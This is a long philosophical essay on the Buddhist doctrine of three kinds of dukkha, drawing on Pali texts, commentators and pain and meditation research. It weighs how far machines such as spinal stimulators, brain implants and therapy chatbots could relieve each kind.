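# The three forms of dukkha and which of them an AI system could reduce

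## What dukkha means and the three forms the texts distinguish

Dukkha (Sanskrit duḥkha) is the Pali word that Buddhists use for what is wrong with ordinary life, and English translators usually render it "suffering". It covers toothache and grief, the disappointment that comes with pleasures because they end, and an unsatisfactoriness that Buddhists find even in moments when nothing hurts. Pali is the language of the scriptures of Theravāda, the Buddhism of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. Two short discourses in those scriptures list three forms of dukkha: painful suffering, the suffering of change and conditioned suffering. Whether an AI system or any other machine could reduce dukkha depends on the form, because the forms have different causes and removing one cause may leave the others in place.

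In the closing essay of *The Three Basic Facts of Existence II* (Burton, Story and colleagues, 1973), the English monk Ñāṇamoli Thera finds no English word that covers the full meaning of dukkha. Translators usually use "pain" for painful feeling and "suffering" for the wider sense, which includes pain that has not happened yet. Ñāṇamoli also lists "ill", "unsatisfactoriness", "insecurity" and "anguish". The American monk Thanissaro, in *Dukkha Sutta*, prefers "stress".

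The word's origin is also unsettled. Buddhaghosa's fifth-century manual of Theravāda doctrine, *The Path of Purification* (*Visuddhimagga XVI-30*), splits it into *du*, "vile", and *kham*, "empty". Dukkha is vile because it is full of dangers, and empty because it lacks the permanence, beauty, pleasure and self that careless people attribute to it. Some modern philologists instead derive the word from a term for a badly fitting axle hole, which gives a rough ride, and others from "standing badly". "Unsteady" fits well in the parts of the doctrine where "suffering" sounds like an exaggeration.

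Dukkha is the subject of the four noble truths, which tradition places in the Buddha's first sermon, in northern India some twenty-five centuries ago. The truths are that dukkha exists, that it originates in craving, that it can cease, and that a path leads to its cessation. The corresponding tasks are to understand dukkha fully, abandon its origin, realise its cessation and develop the path. Buddhaghosa thought the order was deliberate. Dukkha comes first because it is obvious and common to all living beings. Its origin comes next, to show that dukkha neither arises by itself nor comes from a creator god. Cessation follows because an effect stops when its cause stops. This last step makes it reasonable to ask about outside help, because if dukkha has causes, one can ask which of them a proposed remedy affects.

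*The Book of Analysis*, a translation of one of the systematic works in the Pali canon, gives the standard list of what falls under the first truth. The list includes birth, old age, death, sorrow, physical and mental pain, despair, meeting what one dislikes, parting from what one likes and not getting what one wishes. (The version in the first sermon adds illness.) A person doesn't need to be a Buddhist to agree with these items. The final item, that "in brief" the five aggregates as objects of grasping are dukkha, is stranger.

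The aggregates are the groups of bodily and mental events that Buddhists say make up a person. *The First Truth* lists them as form, which covers everything physical, and feeling, perception, fabrications and consciousness, which together cover everything mental. "Fabrications" are intentions and other mental activities that shape experience. Buddhists claim that a person consists of nothing else. Bhikkhu Khantipālo, another contributor to the collection by Burton and colleagues, says the usual mistake is to picture a self inside the body and mind, like an owner in a shop. Counting the aggregates as dukkha, alongside bereavement and old age, therefore applies the term to all of an ordinary person's experience, including the pleasant parts.

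Buddhists believe in rebirth, in which the stream of mental events continues after death into another life. Past actions (kamma) set its direction, but no soul passes from one life to the next. Buddhists also hold that this process can end in nirvana (*nibbāna* in Pali), which Ñāṇamoli describes as the exhaustion of craving. A liberated person, either a Buddha or an *arahant*, is someone in whom craving and ignorance have ended.

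### From contact to clinging

Craving also has causes, and the account of how it arises is fairly mechanical. *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics* (Harris, 2014) illustrates it with the example of an apple.

When a person sees an apple, visual consciousness arises from the eye and the apple, and Buddhists call the meeting of the three contact. Contact brings feeling (*vedanā*), which here means only the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of the experience, rather than an emotion. The Buddhist Publication Society's *Contemplation of Feeling* adds that the first feeling from a sight, sound, smell or taste is always neutral, though pleasure or displeasure may follow, whereas touch can please or hurt at once. Any emotional or moral value the person attaches to the feeling comes later still.

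The sight of the apple becomes pleasant, an impulse to reach for it follows, and biting into it brings more pleasure. On Harris's account, the problem begins only when the mind turns a rapid series of impressions (red, smooth, sweet, a crunch) into one lasting apple that belongs to one lasting eater. This is ignorance (*avijjā*), which is less a lack of information than a habit of taking impermanent, dependent things to be lasting, independent and able to satisfy. Ignorance leads to craving (*taṇhā*), the demand that the experience continue or, if it is unpleasant, that it stop. Craving then intensifies into clinging, in which the person actively pursues the thing. If a housemate has already claimed the apple, resentment and envy soon follow.

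Craving in this sense is stronger than a preference. A liberated person has the same senses as anyone else and still enjoys the taste of an apple. They still call it an apple, much as one calls a group of trees a forest without supposing that the forest is a further object beyond the trees. They also feel pain. Early texts describe the Buddha as ill and as having a splinter in his foot. But these feelings do not lead to craving. Ñāṇamoli likewise calls feeling the principal condition for craving, provided that ignorance is present.

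Some of the sources may not support so neat a picture. Kramer reports that the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu (fourth or fifth century) defines a pleasant feeling by the wish to be reunited with it once it has gone. If some wish for repetition is part of what makes a feeling pleasant, then enjoying the apple is harder to separate from craving another than Harris's kitchen example suggests.

The steps from contact to clinging are part of a longer sequence called dependent origination, in which each link is the condition for the next. The sequence starts with ignorance, followed by volitional formations and then consciousness. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Suttantabhājanīyaṁ* lists the later links in Pali and English: consciousness, mind and bodily form, the six sense spheres (the sixth is the mind), contact, feeling, craving, attachment (clinging), continuation, birth, and then ageing, death and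 grief. Traditional readers take these links to span more than one life, so clinging now is part of the reason there is a birth later.

### Two short lists and their commentators

The threefold division rests on very little scripture. In SN 38.14, a discourse in the Saṃyutta Nikāya, a wandering ascetic named Jambukhādaka visits Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, in a village in Magadha. He says that people keep talking about dukkha and asks what it is. Sāriputta names three forms, which Thanissaro translates as the stressfulness of pain, of fabrication and of change. Without asking what these mean, Jambukhādaka asks whether there is a way to comprehend them. Sāriputta answers with the noble eightfold path: right view, resolve, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration. Jambukhādaka approves, and the conversation ends.

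The other discourse, SN 45.165, is shorter still. The Buddha gives a group of monks the same three names in the same order. In Walshe's translation, *Dukkhata Sutta*, monks should cultivate the eightfold path to understand the three forms and also for their "ending and abandonment". Neither discourse gives a separate remedy for each form, and a person practises the same path for all three.

For definitions, readers have to turn to writers who lived centuries later. Walshe supplies them in his notes. Bhikkhu Bodhi, whose translation of the conversation with Jambukhādaka appears in dhamma.gift's *Suffering*, has a note referring readers to Buddhaghosa. The definitions could still be correct, but the doctrine as now taught is partly the commentators' work, and its meaning may have shifted. Ruzsa (2003), in *The Types of Suffering in the Mahāvyutpatti and the Pāli Canon*, argues that conditioned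 suffering probably first meant the suffering inherent in anything composite.

Buddhaghosa defines the three forms while explaining why birth counts as dukkha, in a passage that tipitaka.theravada.su's *Рождение* ("Birth") prints in Pali beside Ñāṇamoli's English. Painful suffering is painful feeling, bodily or mental, and is called suffering because of its nature, its common name and the fact that it hurts. The suffering of change is pleasant feeling, because it causes pain when it changes. Conditioned suffering covers neutral feeling and all the remaining "formations of the three planes", because they are "oppressed by rise and fall". A formation is anything that depends on causes. The three planes are the levels of existence in Buddhist cosmology, from the world of the senses up to immaterial heavens, so the definition covers every place where a being could be born. Walshe takes this to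 mean that no final satisfaction is possible within such an existence, though commentators differ on where the problem lies.

In the same passage Buddhaghosa divides suffering in two further ways. The first depends on whether an onlooker can see it. Earache, toothache and the "fever" of lust or hatred are concealed suffering, since nobody else knows about them without asking, while the effects of torture are exposed suffering, since anyone can see them. The second separates direct from indirect suffering. Only painful feeling is direct suffering. Birth, ageing and everything else listed under the first truth are indirect suffering, because they are the basis for some kind of suffering. Even Buddhaghosa, a thoroughly orthodox Theravāda writer, thus gave felt pain a special standing. This lends some support to the view that only pain is suffering in the strict sense, but the support is limited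 because he still counts the rest as dukkha that a person has reason to escape.

Vasubandhu made the scheme tidier by pairing each form with one of the three feelings. Painful feeling goes with painful suffering, pleasant feeling with the suffering of change, and neutral feeling with conditioned suffering. The pairing also extends to objects and states of awareness. In Harris's example, the wasp and the awareness of its sting count as painful suffering, as does the pain itself.

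The three forms of dukkha overlap, so they don't each correspond to a single kind of feeling. Vasubandhu's commentary pairs neutral feeling with conditioned suffering only because neutral feeling has no other kind of suffering. Pains and pleasures also depend on causes, so they are conditioned too. The apple can provide an example of each form.

| Feeling | Forms of dukkha that apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
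| Painful | Painful suffering and conditioned suffering | A bite of the apple catches a bad tooth |
| Pleasant | Suffering of change and conditioned suffering | The apple is delicious, and soon there is only a core |
| Neutral | Conditioned suffering alone | Someone who is not hungry glances at the apple and looks away |

Newcomers reasonably doubt that neutral experience is dukkha, since nothing about an idle glance at a piece of fruit seems to need a remedy. Buddhists reply that the glance depends on eyesight, light, a functioning brain and many other things the person does not control, that any of these can fail, and that an ordinary mind meets whatever comes next with the same ignorance and craving as before. Whether that amounts to suffering in any sense an outsider should accept depends on how one reads "conditioned".

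If the eater is sad when the apple is finished, the sadness is an unpleasant feeling and so, strictly, painful suffering. Harris points out that Buddhist texts are inconsistent here and sometimes call this sadness the suffering of change. The stricter usage is more helpful for judging remedies. Comforting someone after a loss relieves painful suffering, but the suffering of change was already there while they were enjoying themselves, in the fact that the enjoyment would end and, on some accounts, in its failure to satisfy even while it lasted.

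The overlap also affects how much suffering a remedy can be said to remove. A painkiller that works perfectly turns a painful feeling into a neutral one. In Vasubandhu's scheme, this removes the painful suffering completely, which is a real benefit, but the neutral feeling that replaces the pain is still conditioned.

Harris gives a grimmer example, in which friends try to persuade someone to leave an abusive partner. They can remind the person how bad the abuse was, which appeals to painful suffering. They can say that the happy periods are only intervals before the abuse starts again, which appeals to the suffering of change. If the person answers that the good and quiet times still outweigh the bad ones, the friends can say that the good times are not really good, because worry about the next attack is present in all of them. Harris compares this last argument to the case for conditioned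 suffering. It depends on looking at the whole relationship and can't be reached by adding up good and bad days.

The pairing with three feelings spread well beyond India, with some changes. In China, Tao-sheng's *Causes of the Three Kinds of Suffering*, part of a fifth-century commentary on the Lotus Sutra, treats the feelings as causes of the three forms. In his account, people typically react with anger to what is painful, with desire to what is pleasant, and with a kind of stupidity when a feeling is neither. These reactions lead to action, and action leads to further lives. Among translations from the Tibetan canon, 84000's *སྡུག་བསྔལ་གསུམ།*, a glossary entry on the "three sufferings", uses "potential suffering" instead of conditioned suffering. That is easier to grasp than "oppressed by rise and fall", but it commits the translator to a particular view of what the problem is.

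### Where an external system can act

An external system is any agent or device other than the sufferer, such as a dentist, a friend, a thermostat or an AI. It can change a person's circumstances, their body or brain, or what they learn and practise. This three-way division is a modern convenience with no counterpart in the commentaries, but the chain from contact to clinging shows roughly where each kind of change acts.

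Changing a person's circumstances mostly affects which contacts occur. For example, someone might shut the window before a wasp gets in, or keep the fruit bowl full. An AI that warns of a gas leak or helps a tenant fight an eviction works the same way, and it may leave the person's mind unchanged.

Changing the body or brain alters what happens after contact. When the jaw is numbed, biting on a bad tooth no longer hurts. Interventions of this kind include drugs, surgery and electrical stimulation, along with any AI that designs or steers them. An anaesthetic acts on feeling. Buddhaghosa and Vasubandhu had no occasion to consider whether another such intervention could act further along, on craving or on the ignorance behind it. That question has to be settled by looking at what these interventions do.

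The eightfold path takes the route of changing what a person learns and practises, by training how they see, act and pay attention. A teacher, human or artificial, can explain the path, correct mistakes and keep a student at it, but the student has to do the practising. A headset that tells a meditator when their attention has drifted also works on practice. If it stimulates the brain as well, it combines two routes, which makes it harder to tell which one helped.

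## Painful suffering: what it is and how far machines can relieve it

Painful suffering consists of unpleasant feelings, both physical and emotional. Harris's examples include a stubbed toe, a smell of decay, embarrassment, frustration and grief. On Harris's account, the suffering of change and conditioned suffering arise only where ignorance and craving have distorted how a person perceives things, whereas a stubbed toe hurts regardless. A dentist can therefore relieve painful suffering without changing the patient's outlook, and in principle so can a machine.

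Mental pain complicates this because much of it, such as the grief of someone who wanted a thing to last, does depend on craving. People also get upset about their bodily pain, which the Buddha discusses in SN 36.6, a short discourse that modern writers on meditation often retell.

### The two arrows

The Buddha says that an "untaught worldling" and a "well-taught noble disciple" both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings, and he asks his monks how the two differ. When the worldling feels bodily pain, he worries, weeps and beats his breast. He then has two feelings, one bodily and one mental, like a man hit by one arrow and then another. (Nyanaponika, in *Sallatha Sutta*, uses "dart".) The disciple has the same bodily pain without the distress, like a man hit by only one arrow. Tan (2003), in *Sall’atthena Sutta*, cites an ancient commentary according to which the second arrow lands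 a finger's breadth or two from the first and hurts more.

In the discourse, both arrows are painful feelings, so both are painful suffering. Retellings usually call the first arrow pain and the second suffering, which misdescribes the second. The Chinese version also supports reading both arrows as painful feelings. In Dharma Pearls' *The Related Discourses*, the arrows are poisoned, and the disciple has the physical feeling, but the mental one "doesn't arise". The Chinese and Pali collections probably came down through different Buddhist schools, so this reading doesn't depend on the wording of one of them.

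The vocabulary also fits the slogan poorly. According to Sumanacara, *dukkha* mainly means physical pain when it appears beside *domanassa*, the word for mental pain. SN 36.6 contains such a list (sorrow, lamentation, physical pain, mental pain and despair). There, the word that translators usually render as "suffering" means mere pain in the slogan's sense.

An AI built to minimise felt pain therefore already aims at both arrows if its measure of pain includes mental distress such as dread, panic and self-reproach. Critics could fault it on other grounds, but not for overlooking the second arrow. A nerve block targets only the first arrow, while antidepressants and talking therapies target the second directly, often in people whose first arrow nobody can remove.

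Retellings of the discourse usually omit its account of the lasting effects of pain. The worldling resents his pain, and the resentment strengthens an underlying tendency (*anusaya*), a disposition that lies dormant until something triggers it. He then seeks sensual pleasure because he knows no other escape from pain, and this strengthens a tendency to lust. He also doesn't understand how feelings arise and end, so he develops a tendency to ignorance about neutral feeling. In this way, a single toothache can strengthen the causes of the other forms of dukkha.

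According to the commentary, the escape the worldling doesn't know about is mental concentration together with the path and its results. A machine that answered every pain with entertainment would give him more of the escape he already has, which would relieve painful suffering but might well strengthen the lust. A machine that stopped pain before he had time to resent it is harder to judge. Presumably his tendency to resist pain would get fewer chances to grow. But Tan notes that only attaining the path uproots such tendencies, so he would still tend to resist any pain the machine failed to stop.

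### Pain after liberation

The commentary identifies the noble disciple of SN 36.6 mainly with the arahant, but extends the description to the "non-returner", who is one stage short of full liberation. According to the commentary, as Tan reports it, both have abandoned aversion and so no longer have mental pain, but anyone with a body, including a Buddha, can still feel bodily pain.

The scriptures support the claim about bodily pain well. Besides the splinter in his foot, the Buddha suffered from indigestion. Access to Insight's *Nibbana as Living Experience / The Buddha and The Arahant* also argues that an arahant who felt no pain would not know if part of his body was badly injured or burnt. Anālayo (2010), in *Channa's Suicide in the Saṃyukta-āgama*, cites several discourses in which the Buddha has a bad back and asks a senior disciple to teach in his place so he can rest.

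Later commentators seem to have found the Buddha's bad back embarrassing, which is how Anālayo interprets their explanations. Some said that the Buddha really wanted to use a new assembly hall in all four postures (walking, standing, sitting and lying down), and others that he was giving his disciples an opportunity to teach. It is surely more likely that his back hurt and he acted to relieve it. A person without craving can evidently still prefer relief to pain and act on that preference.

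It is less settled whether liberated people feel mental pain. According to SN 36.6 and *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early dialogue between a monk and a king, they don't. Sumanacara reaches the same conclusion from the Pali texts as a whole. Harris collects evidence that they do. In one early discourse, the Buddha hesitates to teach because teaching foolish people would be wearying and troublesome. Texts from the Mahāyāna, the broad movement that includes most East Asian and Tibetan Buddhism, describe bodhisattvas (people working towards Buddhahood for the sake of others) whose compassion causes them mental pain.

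Harris sees no objection in principle to a Buddha's having such pain, because all feeling, including mental feeling, arises at a stage of perception that ignorance need not affect. On this view, a liberated person still cannot have mental pain that comes from craving, such as frustration at losing something. This is partly compatible with SN 36.6, where the mental pain is the worldling's distress at his own bodily pain. The simile does not settle whether someone else's injury could pain a Buddha, although the commentary rules out mental pain more generally. If Harris is right, some mental pain would remain after any amount of training, and a helper who wanted to relieve a bodhisattva's grief would have to help the people the bodhisattva was grieving for.

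### Whether pain without aversion is suffering

Some present-day writers on ethics and meditation go beyond SN 36.6 and hold that pain without aversion, meaning craving turned against an experience, is not suffering at all. On this view, a pain is bad because of the aversion to it, not because it is unpleasant. Some people enjoy the strain of hard exercise or watch a blood test with interest, while others hate the same experiences. The bodily sensations are presumably much alike, so the difference must lie in the response. These writers also point out that people suffer when nothing hurts, as an addict does when craving a drug. If they are right, pain relief is only palliative, and anyone who wants to reduce suffering should work on aversion.

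They think a person free of aversion would still go to hospital with a knife wound and choose the anaesthetic, much as the Buddha lay down when his back hurt, so they are not recommending indifference. Some of them also concede that less painful living conditions are probably the best anyone can offer animals, which can't take up meditation.

The everyday examples of exercise and blood tests give the claim only limited support, because they involve mild, brief pains that people accept for a purpose. People react to these pains very differently, which is good evidence that the reaction matters, but doesn't show that the unpleasantness contributes nothing, as the claim requires.

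Buddhist texts offer support both for counting pain as suffering and for separating the two. Buddhaghosa counted painful feeling as direct suffering, so he could hardly have denied that the Buddha's back pain was dukkha. But the Buddha ends SN 36.6 by calling the disciple "not fettered to suffering", though the disciple still feels the first arrow, which is bodily pain. Writers who separate pain from suffering are probably using "suffering" for the part of dukkha that craving causes. It is reasonable to single out that part, since it is the part the path can end within a lifetime, but it is narrower than both dukkha and the English word "suffering".

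Mild pains can't show how far machines can relieve painful suffering, but the *Channovādasutta* (MN 144) describes a severe one. In Ñanamoli and Bodhi's translation, two senior monks visit a third, Channa, who is gravely ill. He compares the pain in his head to a strong man tightening a leather strap around it, and the burning in his body to being held over hot coals. He tells them that the pain is getting worse and that he has no desire to live. Sāriputta, one of the visitors, offers to find him suitable food and medicine and to nurse him. Channa answers that he already has all of these.

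Sāriputta then questions him about his senses and mind, and Channa replies, as a liberated person would, that he regards none of them as his own or as a self. The Buddha later speaks of Channa in terms that imply he was liberated. If so, Channa had no aversion, yet his pain was more than he could bear. Most English speakers would say he was suffering terribly, and they might feel misled by a teacher who promised them an end to suffering but meant something compatible with Channa's condition.

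The commentary avoids the difficulty by claiming that Channa had overestimated himself and was not yet liberated. His visitors may have thought so too, since one of them responds with a lesson on how dependence leads to agitation, as if Channa still had something to learn. But Anālayo finds this hard to reconcile with the story. When Sāriputta later asks about Channa's next rebirth, the Buddha reminds him of what Channa had declared about himself, which would be pointless if the declaration had been false. Anālayo suspects that later Buddhists, who were also uncomfortable about the Buddha's back pain, expected an arahant to put up with pain like Channa's.

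A better reply, from Ñanamoli and Bodhi's notes, is that the discourse, read literally, implies that Channa was liberated and that he wanted to be free of unbearable pain but felt no aversion to it. Anālayo finds some support for this elsewhere in the canon, where the comparisons Channa uses also describe the pain the future Buddha felt when he practised holding his breath as an ascetic. In that account, the Buddha says the pain did not take over his mind. The comparisons may therefore convey how severe Channa's pain was without implying that he was distressed.

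This reply keeps the doctrine consistent, but it undermines the claim that pain without aversion is not suffering. If someone with no aversion can find a pain unbearable, the pain alone gives him a strong reason to want it gone, and refusing to call it suffering seems to gain little. One can still claim, more modestly, that aversion adds to pain, perhaps enormously, and that training can remove what it adds. Machines that help relieve pain would then be useful even to people without aversion. An effective painkiller would have helped Channa whatever his attainments, and his friends had no way to offer him one.

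### How far intensity and unpleasantness separate

Pain researchers commonly ask people to rate both how intense a pain is and how unpleasant it is. If the two ratings always rose and fell together, it would be hard to believe that a disciple could feel the first arrow fully and the second not at all.

The intensity of pain and its unpleasantness don't always change together. *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (Perlman et al., 2010) describes an experiment in which novices and long-term meditators were exposed to painful heat during two kinds of practice. In focused attention, they concentrated on a cross and away from the heat. In open monitoring, they stayed aware of whatever they felt, including the pain, without judging or reacting to it. During open monitoring, the long-term meditators found the heat less unpleasant than the novices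 did, but no less intense. Focused attention made no significant difference.

A later experiment by Lutz and colleagues, summarised in *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, had a similar result. The researchers heated the left wrists of 14 long-term practitioners and 14 people with no experience of mindfulness to as much as 49°C. The practitioners rated the pain about as intense as the novices did, but clearly less unpleasant. During the heat, brain regions that respond to important events were more active in the practitioners, which suggests that they were not blocking out the pain. Before the heat, those regions were less active in the practitioners, which the researchers interpreted as less anxious anticipation. In that period, one of these regions was less active in people with more hours of practice, and *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*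 reports that this association held after adjusting for age. But the participants were not assigned to meditate, so people who already bore pain calmly may have been more likely to keep practising.

Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues (2022) based the experiment in *The Two Arrows of Pain* on SN 36.6. They recruited 12 Theravāda monks and nuns from monasteries in England and Italy, who had meditated for about 25,800 hours on average, and 12 people of similar age who had meditated for 50 to 250 hours. Participants received brief painful electric pulses at rest and during three kinds of meditation: focused attention, open monitoring and loving-kindness (cultivating goodwill towards all beings). After each pulse, participants rated the pain, their aversion to it and their "identification" with it, meaning how far they felt personally involved in it.

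The results only partly fit the simile. The less experienced group responded roughly as expected. Compared with rest, all three meditations lowered their aversion and identification, and two also lowered their pain. In the monastics, meditation lowered identification but left aversion unchanged, perhaps because their aversion was already so low at rest. Only loving-kindness reduced their pain. The monastics had higher pain thresholds than the other group, but among them more hours of practice went with *more* pain. Each group had only 12 people, so any one of these findings is weak evidence on its own.

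Nicolardi and colleagues also tested whether earlier values of one rating helped predict later values of another. Earlier aversion predicted later pain and earlier pain predicted later aversion, while earlier identification predicted later pain. This kind of test can't strictly establish causes, but the results suggest that the two arrows are less separate than in the simile, since a person's reaction to one pulse may affect how much the next one hurts.

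*Waiting for pain*, a study of people anticipating a painful procedure, hints at the same thing. A ten-minute mindfulness recording did not lower their ratings of intensity, but a short instruction to worry raised them. The evidence is weak, because the main statistical test found no overall difference between the groups. Zorn and colleagues observed in *Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory-affective uncoupling of pain* (2020) that results on whether mindfulness separates the sensory and emotional sides of pain are mixed, possibly because the studies cover such different practices and levels of skill.

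Neurologists have described a more extreme separation, called pain asymbolia, in which patients recognise pain but don't mind it. It is very rare, with about thirty reported cases according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. The first, which Schilder and Stengel published in 1928, was a woman who could tell sharp from blunt all over her body, yet hardly reacted and never tried to get away when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six more patients who, according to *Pain suffering and the self*, did not pull away from painful stimuli or flinch at threatening gestures, and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

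Researchers dispute how brain damage produces this. A common explanation is that an injury to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, disconnects the areas that register a sensation from those that give it emotional force. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, some insular injuries do have this effect, and damage to another region, the anterior cingulate cortex, weakens the emotional side of pain but spares the sensory side. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of both regions, along with the amygdala, and still found pain distressing. It also notes that the injuries of Berthier's six patients often spread well beyond the insula, and that nobody had replicated the finding. Surgery or a brain implant meant to remove only the distress would therefore have no agreed target.

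Success would not look much like liberation, either. The Buddha lay down when he noticed that his back hurt, but the patients with asymbolia left themselves open to injury and seem to have lost the ordinary preference for avoiding harm along with the distress. It is doubtful that they even felt the first arrow, because in Buddhist terms a painful feeling is an *unpleasant* one, and a strong sensation with no unpleasantness would count as neutral. This also makes the meditation experiments harder to interpret. When an expert meditator rates a burn as intense but not very unpleasant, the missing part could be the distress at the pain or some of the painfulness of the burn itself, and an unpleasantness rating doesn't distinguish between them.

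### What machines have done for pain and depression

Spinal cord stimulators are the machines that act most directly on the first arrow. A surgeon places electrodes near the spinal cord, and small pulses of current interfere with pain signals on their way to the brain. Older devices deliver a fixed current. The cord shifts slightly whenever the patient coughs or changes posture, so the same setting can be too weak one minute and too strong the next. A closed-loop device measures how the cord responds to each pulse and adjusts the next one.

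In the Evoke trial, Mekhail and colleagues (2020) compared closed-loop and fixed-current spinal cord stimulation in 134 people with chronic back and leg pain. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had which type. After three months, 82% of the closed-loop group had at least halved their pain without taking more painkillers, against 60% of the fixed-current group. After a year the figures were 83% and 61%. The difference is large given that both groups received a working treatment. The closed-loop adjustment follows a simple feedback rule, closer to a thermostat than to an AI, though a learning system could in principle tune more of the settings.

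Devices that read the brain are at an earlier stage. Shirvalkar and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in the brains of four people with severe nerve pain and recorded from them at home for months. A machine-learning program could then predict from the recordings how bad each person's chronic pain was. The signals it relied on tended to differ from those that accompanied brief pain in a laboratory task, so results from experiments that heat people's wrists may not apply to people with chronic pain. Scangos and colleagues (2021) used brain recordings to guide treatment in one patient with severe depression. They found a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her worst symptoms and programmed an implant to respond to it with a few seconds of stimulation elsewhere in the brain. Her symptoms improved quickly, which shows that the method is possible, but one patient is too few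 to tell how often it would work.

All of these devices act through the body or brain, and the current they deliver doesn't repair the cause of the problem. When a patient switches off a spinal stimulator, the pain generally comes back.

Other systems aim to relieve pain through skills that a person learns and practises. Piette and colleagues (2022) tested an early example with 278 American patients, most of them older men, who had chronic back pain. The trial offered everyone ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, which teaches people to pace their activity, relax and question their more catastrophic thoughts about pain. One group had a standard 45-minute session every week. In the other, a program that learned from results used step counts and patients' daily reports to select each patient's contact for the week, which could be the full session, a 15-minute call or a recorded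 message from the therapist.

Three months after the start, the patients whose care the program had adjusted were doing no worse than the standard group on a questionnaire about disability. At six months, 37% of them had improved meaningfully, compared with 19% of the standard group, and 29% had a meaningful reduction in pain intensity, compared with 17%. Their therapists had spent less than half as much time on them. Human therapists did all the treating, but the AI worked out how much help each patient needed, which matters where therapists are scarce. The lessons had ended months before the final measurement, so the patients had evidently kept some benefit that didn't depend on the program.

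Chatbots have since begun to conduct the conversation themselves. Li and colleagues (2023) pooled 15 randomised trials, most of which predate the current kind of language model, and found moderate reductions in depression and distress but no reliable improvement in general well-being. Heinz and colleagues (2025) then tested Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, depressed participants' scores fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by less than 3 without it. At eight weeks, they had fallen by about 8 and 4 points, respectively.

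Patients notice a drop of that size, and if the second arrow is a painful mental feeling, Therabot relieved a fair amount of it. Some of the benefit may have come from having something that answered at any hour, since people on a waiting list get neither attention nor any expectation of improvement. That would be a change in the users' circumstances, and it would probably end when the service did. Therabot also taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which users could keep practising without it. The trial can't separate the two effects because participants still had access to the chatbot during the second four weeks.

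A patient who has learned to notice a catastrophic thought about back pain and let it go has gained some of what the disciple in SN 36.6 has, though probably only a little, and can use it without a phone. The worldling's tendency to resist pain remains however often he manages not to weep, and a worse pain, such as Channa's, may be enough to make him resist again.

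## The suffering of change: why pleasure and security do not satisfy

Vasubandhu explains the suffering of change with a line of scripture: pleasant feeling is "agreeable while it lasts, but suffering in its change" (English version reprinted in Korin 2010, *Abhidharmakosa Karika Study*). In a Pali discourse (MN 44), the nun Dhammadinnā makes the same point and adds that painful feeling is painful while it lasts and pleasant when it changes.

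Harris notes that many commentators use "suffering of change" only for the pain that follows when a pleasure ends. But early Buddhists had many other complaints about pleasure, and Harris counts them all as suffering of change because they all concern pleasant feeling as such. Harris divides these complaints by source. Object-related drawbacks come from the world, where pleasant things are hard to get, hard to keep and certain to end. Subject-related drawbacks come from craving, which no object satisfies however long it lasts. Machines are good at changing the world, so how much of the suffering of change an AI system could reduce depends largely on how much of it is object-related.

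Pleasure does no harm in a mind without craving. In one early discourse, the Buddha claims that in deep meditation he can feel more pleasure than a king with every luxury, and he doesn't treat this pleasure as a danger.

### Losing, guarding and quarrelling

The second-century poet Aśvaghoṣa has the future Buddha argue against worldly life. The young prince has just realised that everything passes, and his father has filled a room with courtesans to tempt him back to royal life. The prince replies that he doesn't despise such pleasures and would enjoy them too if there were no old age, disease or death.

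The prince's objection is surprisingly conditional. He turns down pleasure because of what comes with it in this world, and he names three things that would have to go before he changed his mind. If we read him literally, medicine could in principle resolve his complaint.

Other complaints of this kind concern what people go through before they lose anything. In a discourse that Harris cites, people who want riches endure heat, cold and insect bites to get them, and once they are rich they quarrel and have to guard what they have. Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk, kept exclaiming "what bliss" while he meditated. The other monks assumed he was daydreaming about his palace and took him to the Buddha to be reprimanded. Bhaddiya explained that as king he had lived in constant fear despite all his guards, and that his mind was at ease only now that he owned almost nothing.

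Harris points out that the story doesn't rule out a different solution, since Bhaddiya might have slept soundly in his palace if he had commanded invincible magical golems that were directly under his control. Control matters because human guards can take bribes or want the throne for themselves, which is presumably why having many of them didn't help. An AI that watches over someone's savings or health could offer the security of a golem only if its owner had good reason to trust it, because otherwise the owner would worry about the AI too.

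On the stricter usage, Bhaddiya's fear was painful suffering. Golems would have relieved it and, unlike a sedative, removed one of its causes, but they could not have stopped him from aging. He also found a simpler remedy for the fear, owning so little that nobody would want to take it.

### The leper and his sores

Later in the same poem, Aśvaghoṣa's Buddha is much harsher about pleasure. He says pleasures satisfy a man full of desires no more than firewood satisfies a wind-blown fire, and that such a man would find no relief even in heaven. If this is right, abolishing old age would not have helped the prince.

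In a conversation with a wanderer named Māgandiya (MN 75), the Buddha asks him to imagine a leper who scratches the scabs off his sores and holds his body over a pit of burning charcoal. The more the leper does this, the fouler his wounds grow, yet he gets some enjoyment from it. The Buddha says that people who crave sensual pleasures are in the same position. Harris thinks the image presents the pleasure of scratching as itself a kind of suffering, whatever follows from it, rather than as a good outweighed by the infection it causes. Similar Buddhist images include a starving dog gnawing a bare bone smeared with blood and a person licking honey from the edge of a razor.

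The next part of the conversation partly supports Harris. The leper's friends bring a physician, whose medicine cures him. He no longer envies other lepers their charcoal, and if two strong men dragged him towards the pit he would struggle to get away. Māgandiya agrees that the fire was just as painful to touch before the cure, and that the disease had damaged the man's senses so that he mistook the fire for something pleasant. The physician treats the disease, which ends the man's wish to burn himself, instead of supplying more charcoal or a safer pit.

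On Harris's reading, the suffering of change includes both a faint dissatisfaction throughout an ordinary pleasure and a more obvious pain when it stops. Harris traces both to the same mismatch, which is that people crave something lasting and nothing lasts. The two differ only in the scale at which the mismatch shows. At the scale of daily life, an apple stays much the same for the few minutes it takes to eat, so the disappointment comes afterwards. Buddhist philosophers also analyse experience into events that vanish as soon as they occur, and at that scale craving is frustrated at every moment of the pleasure.

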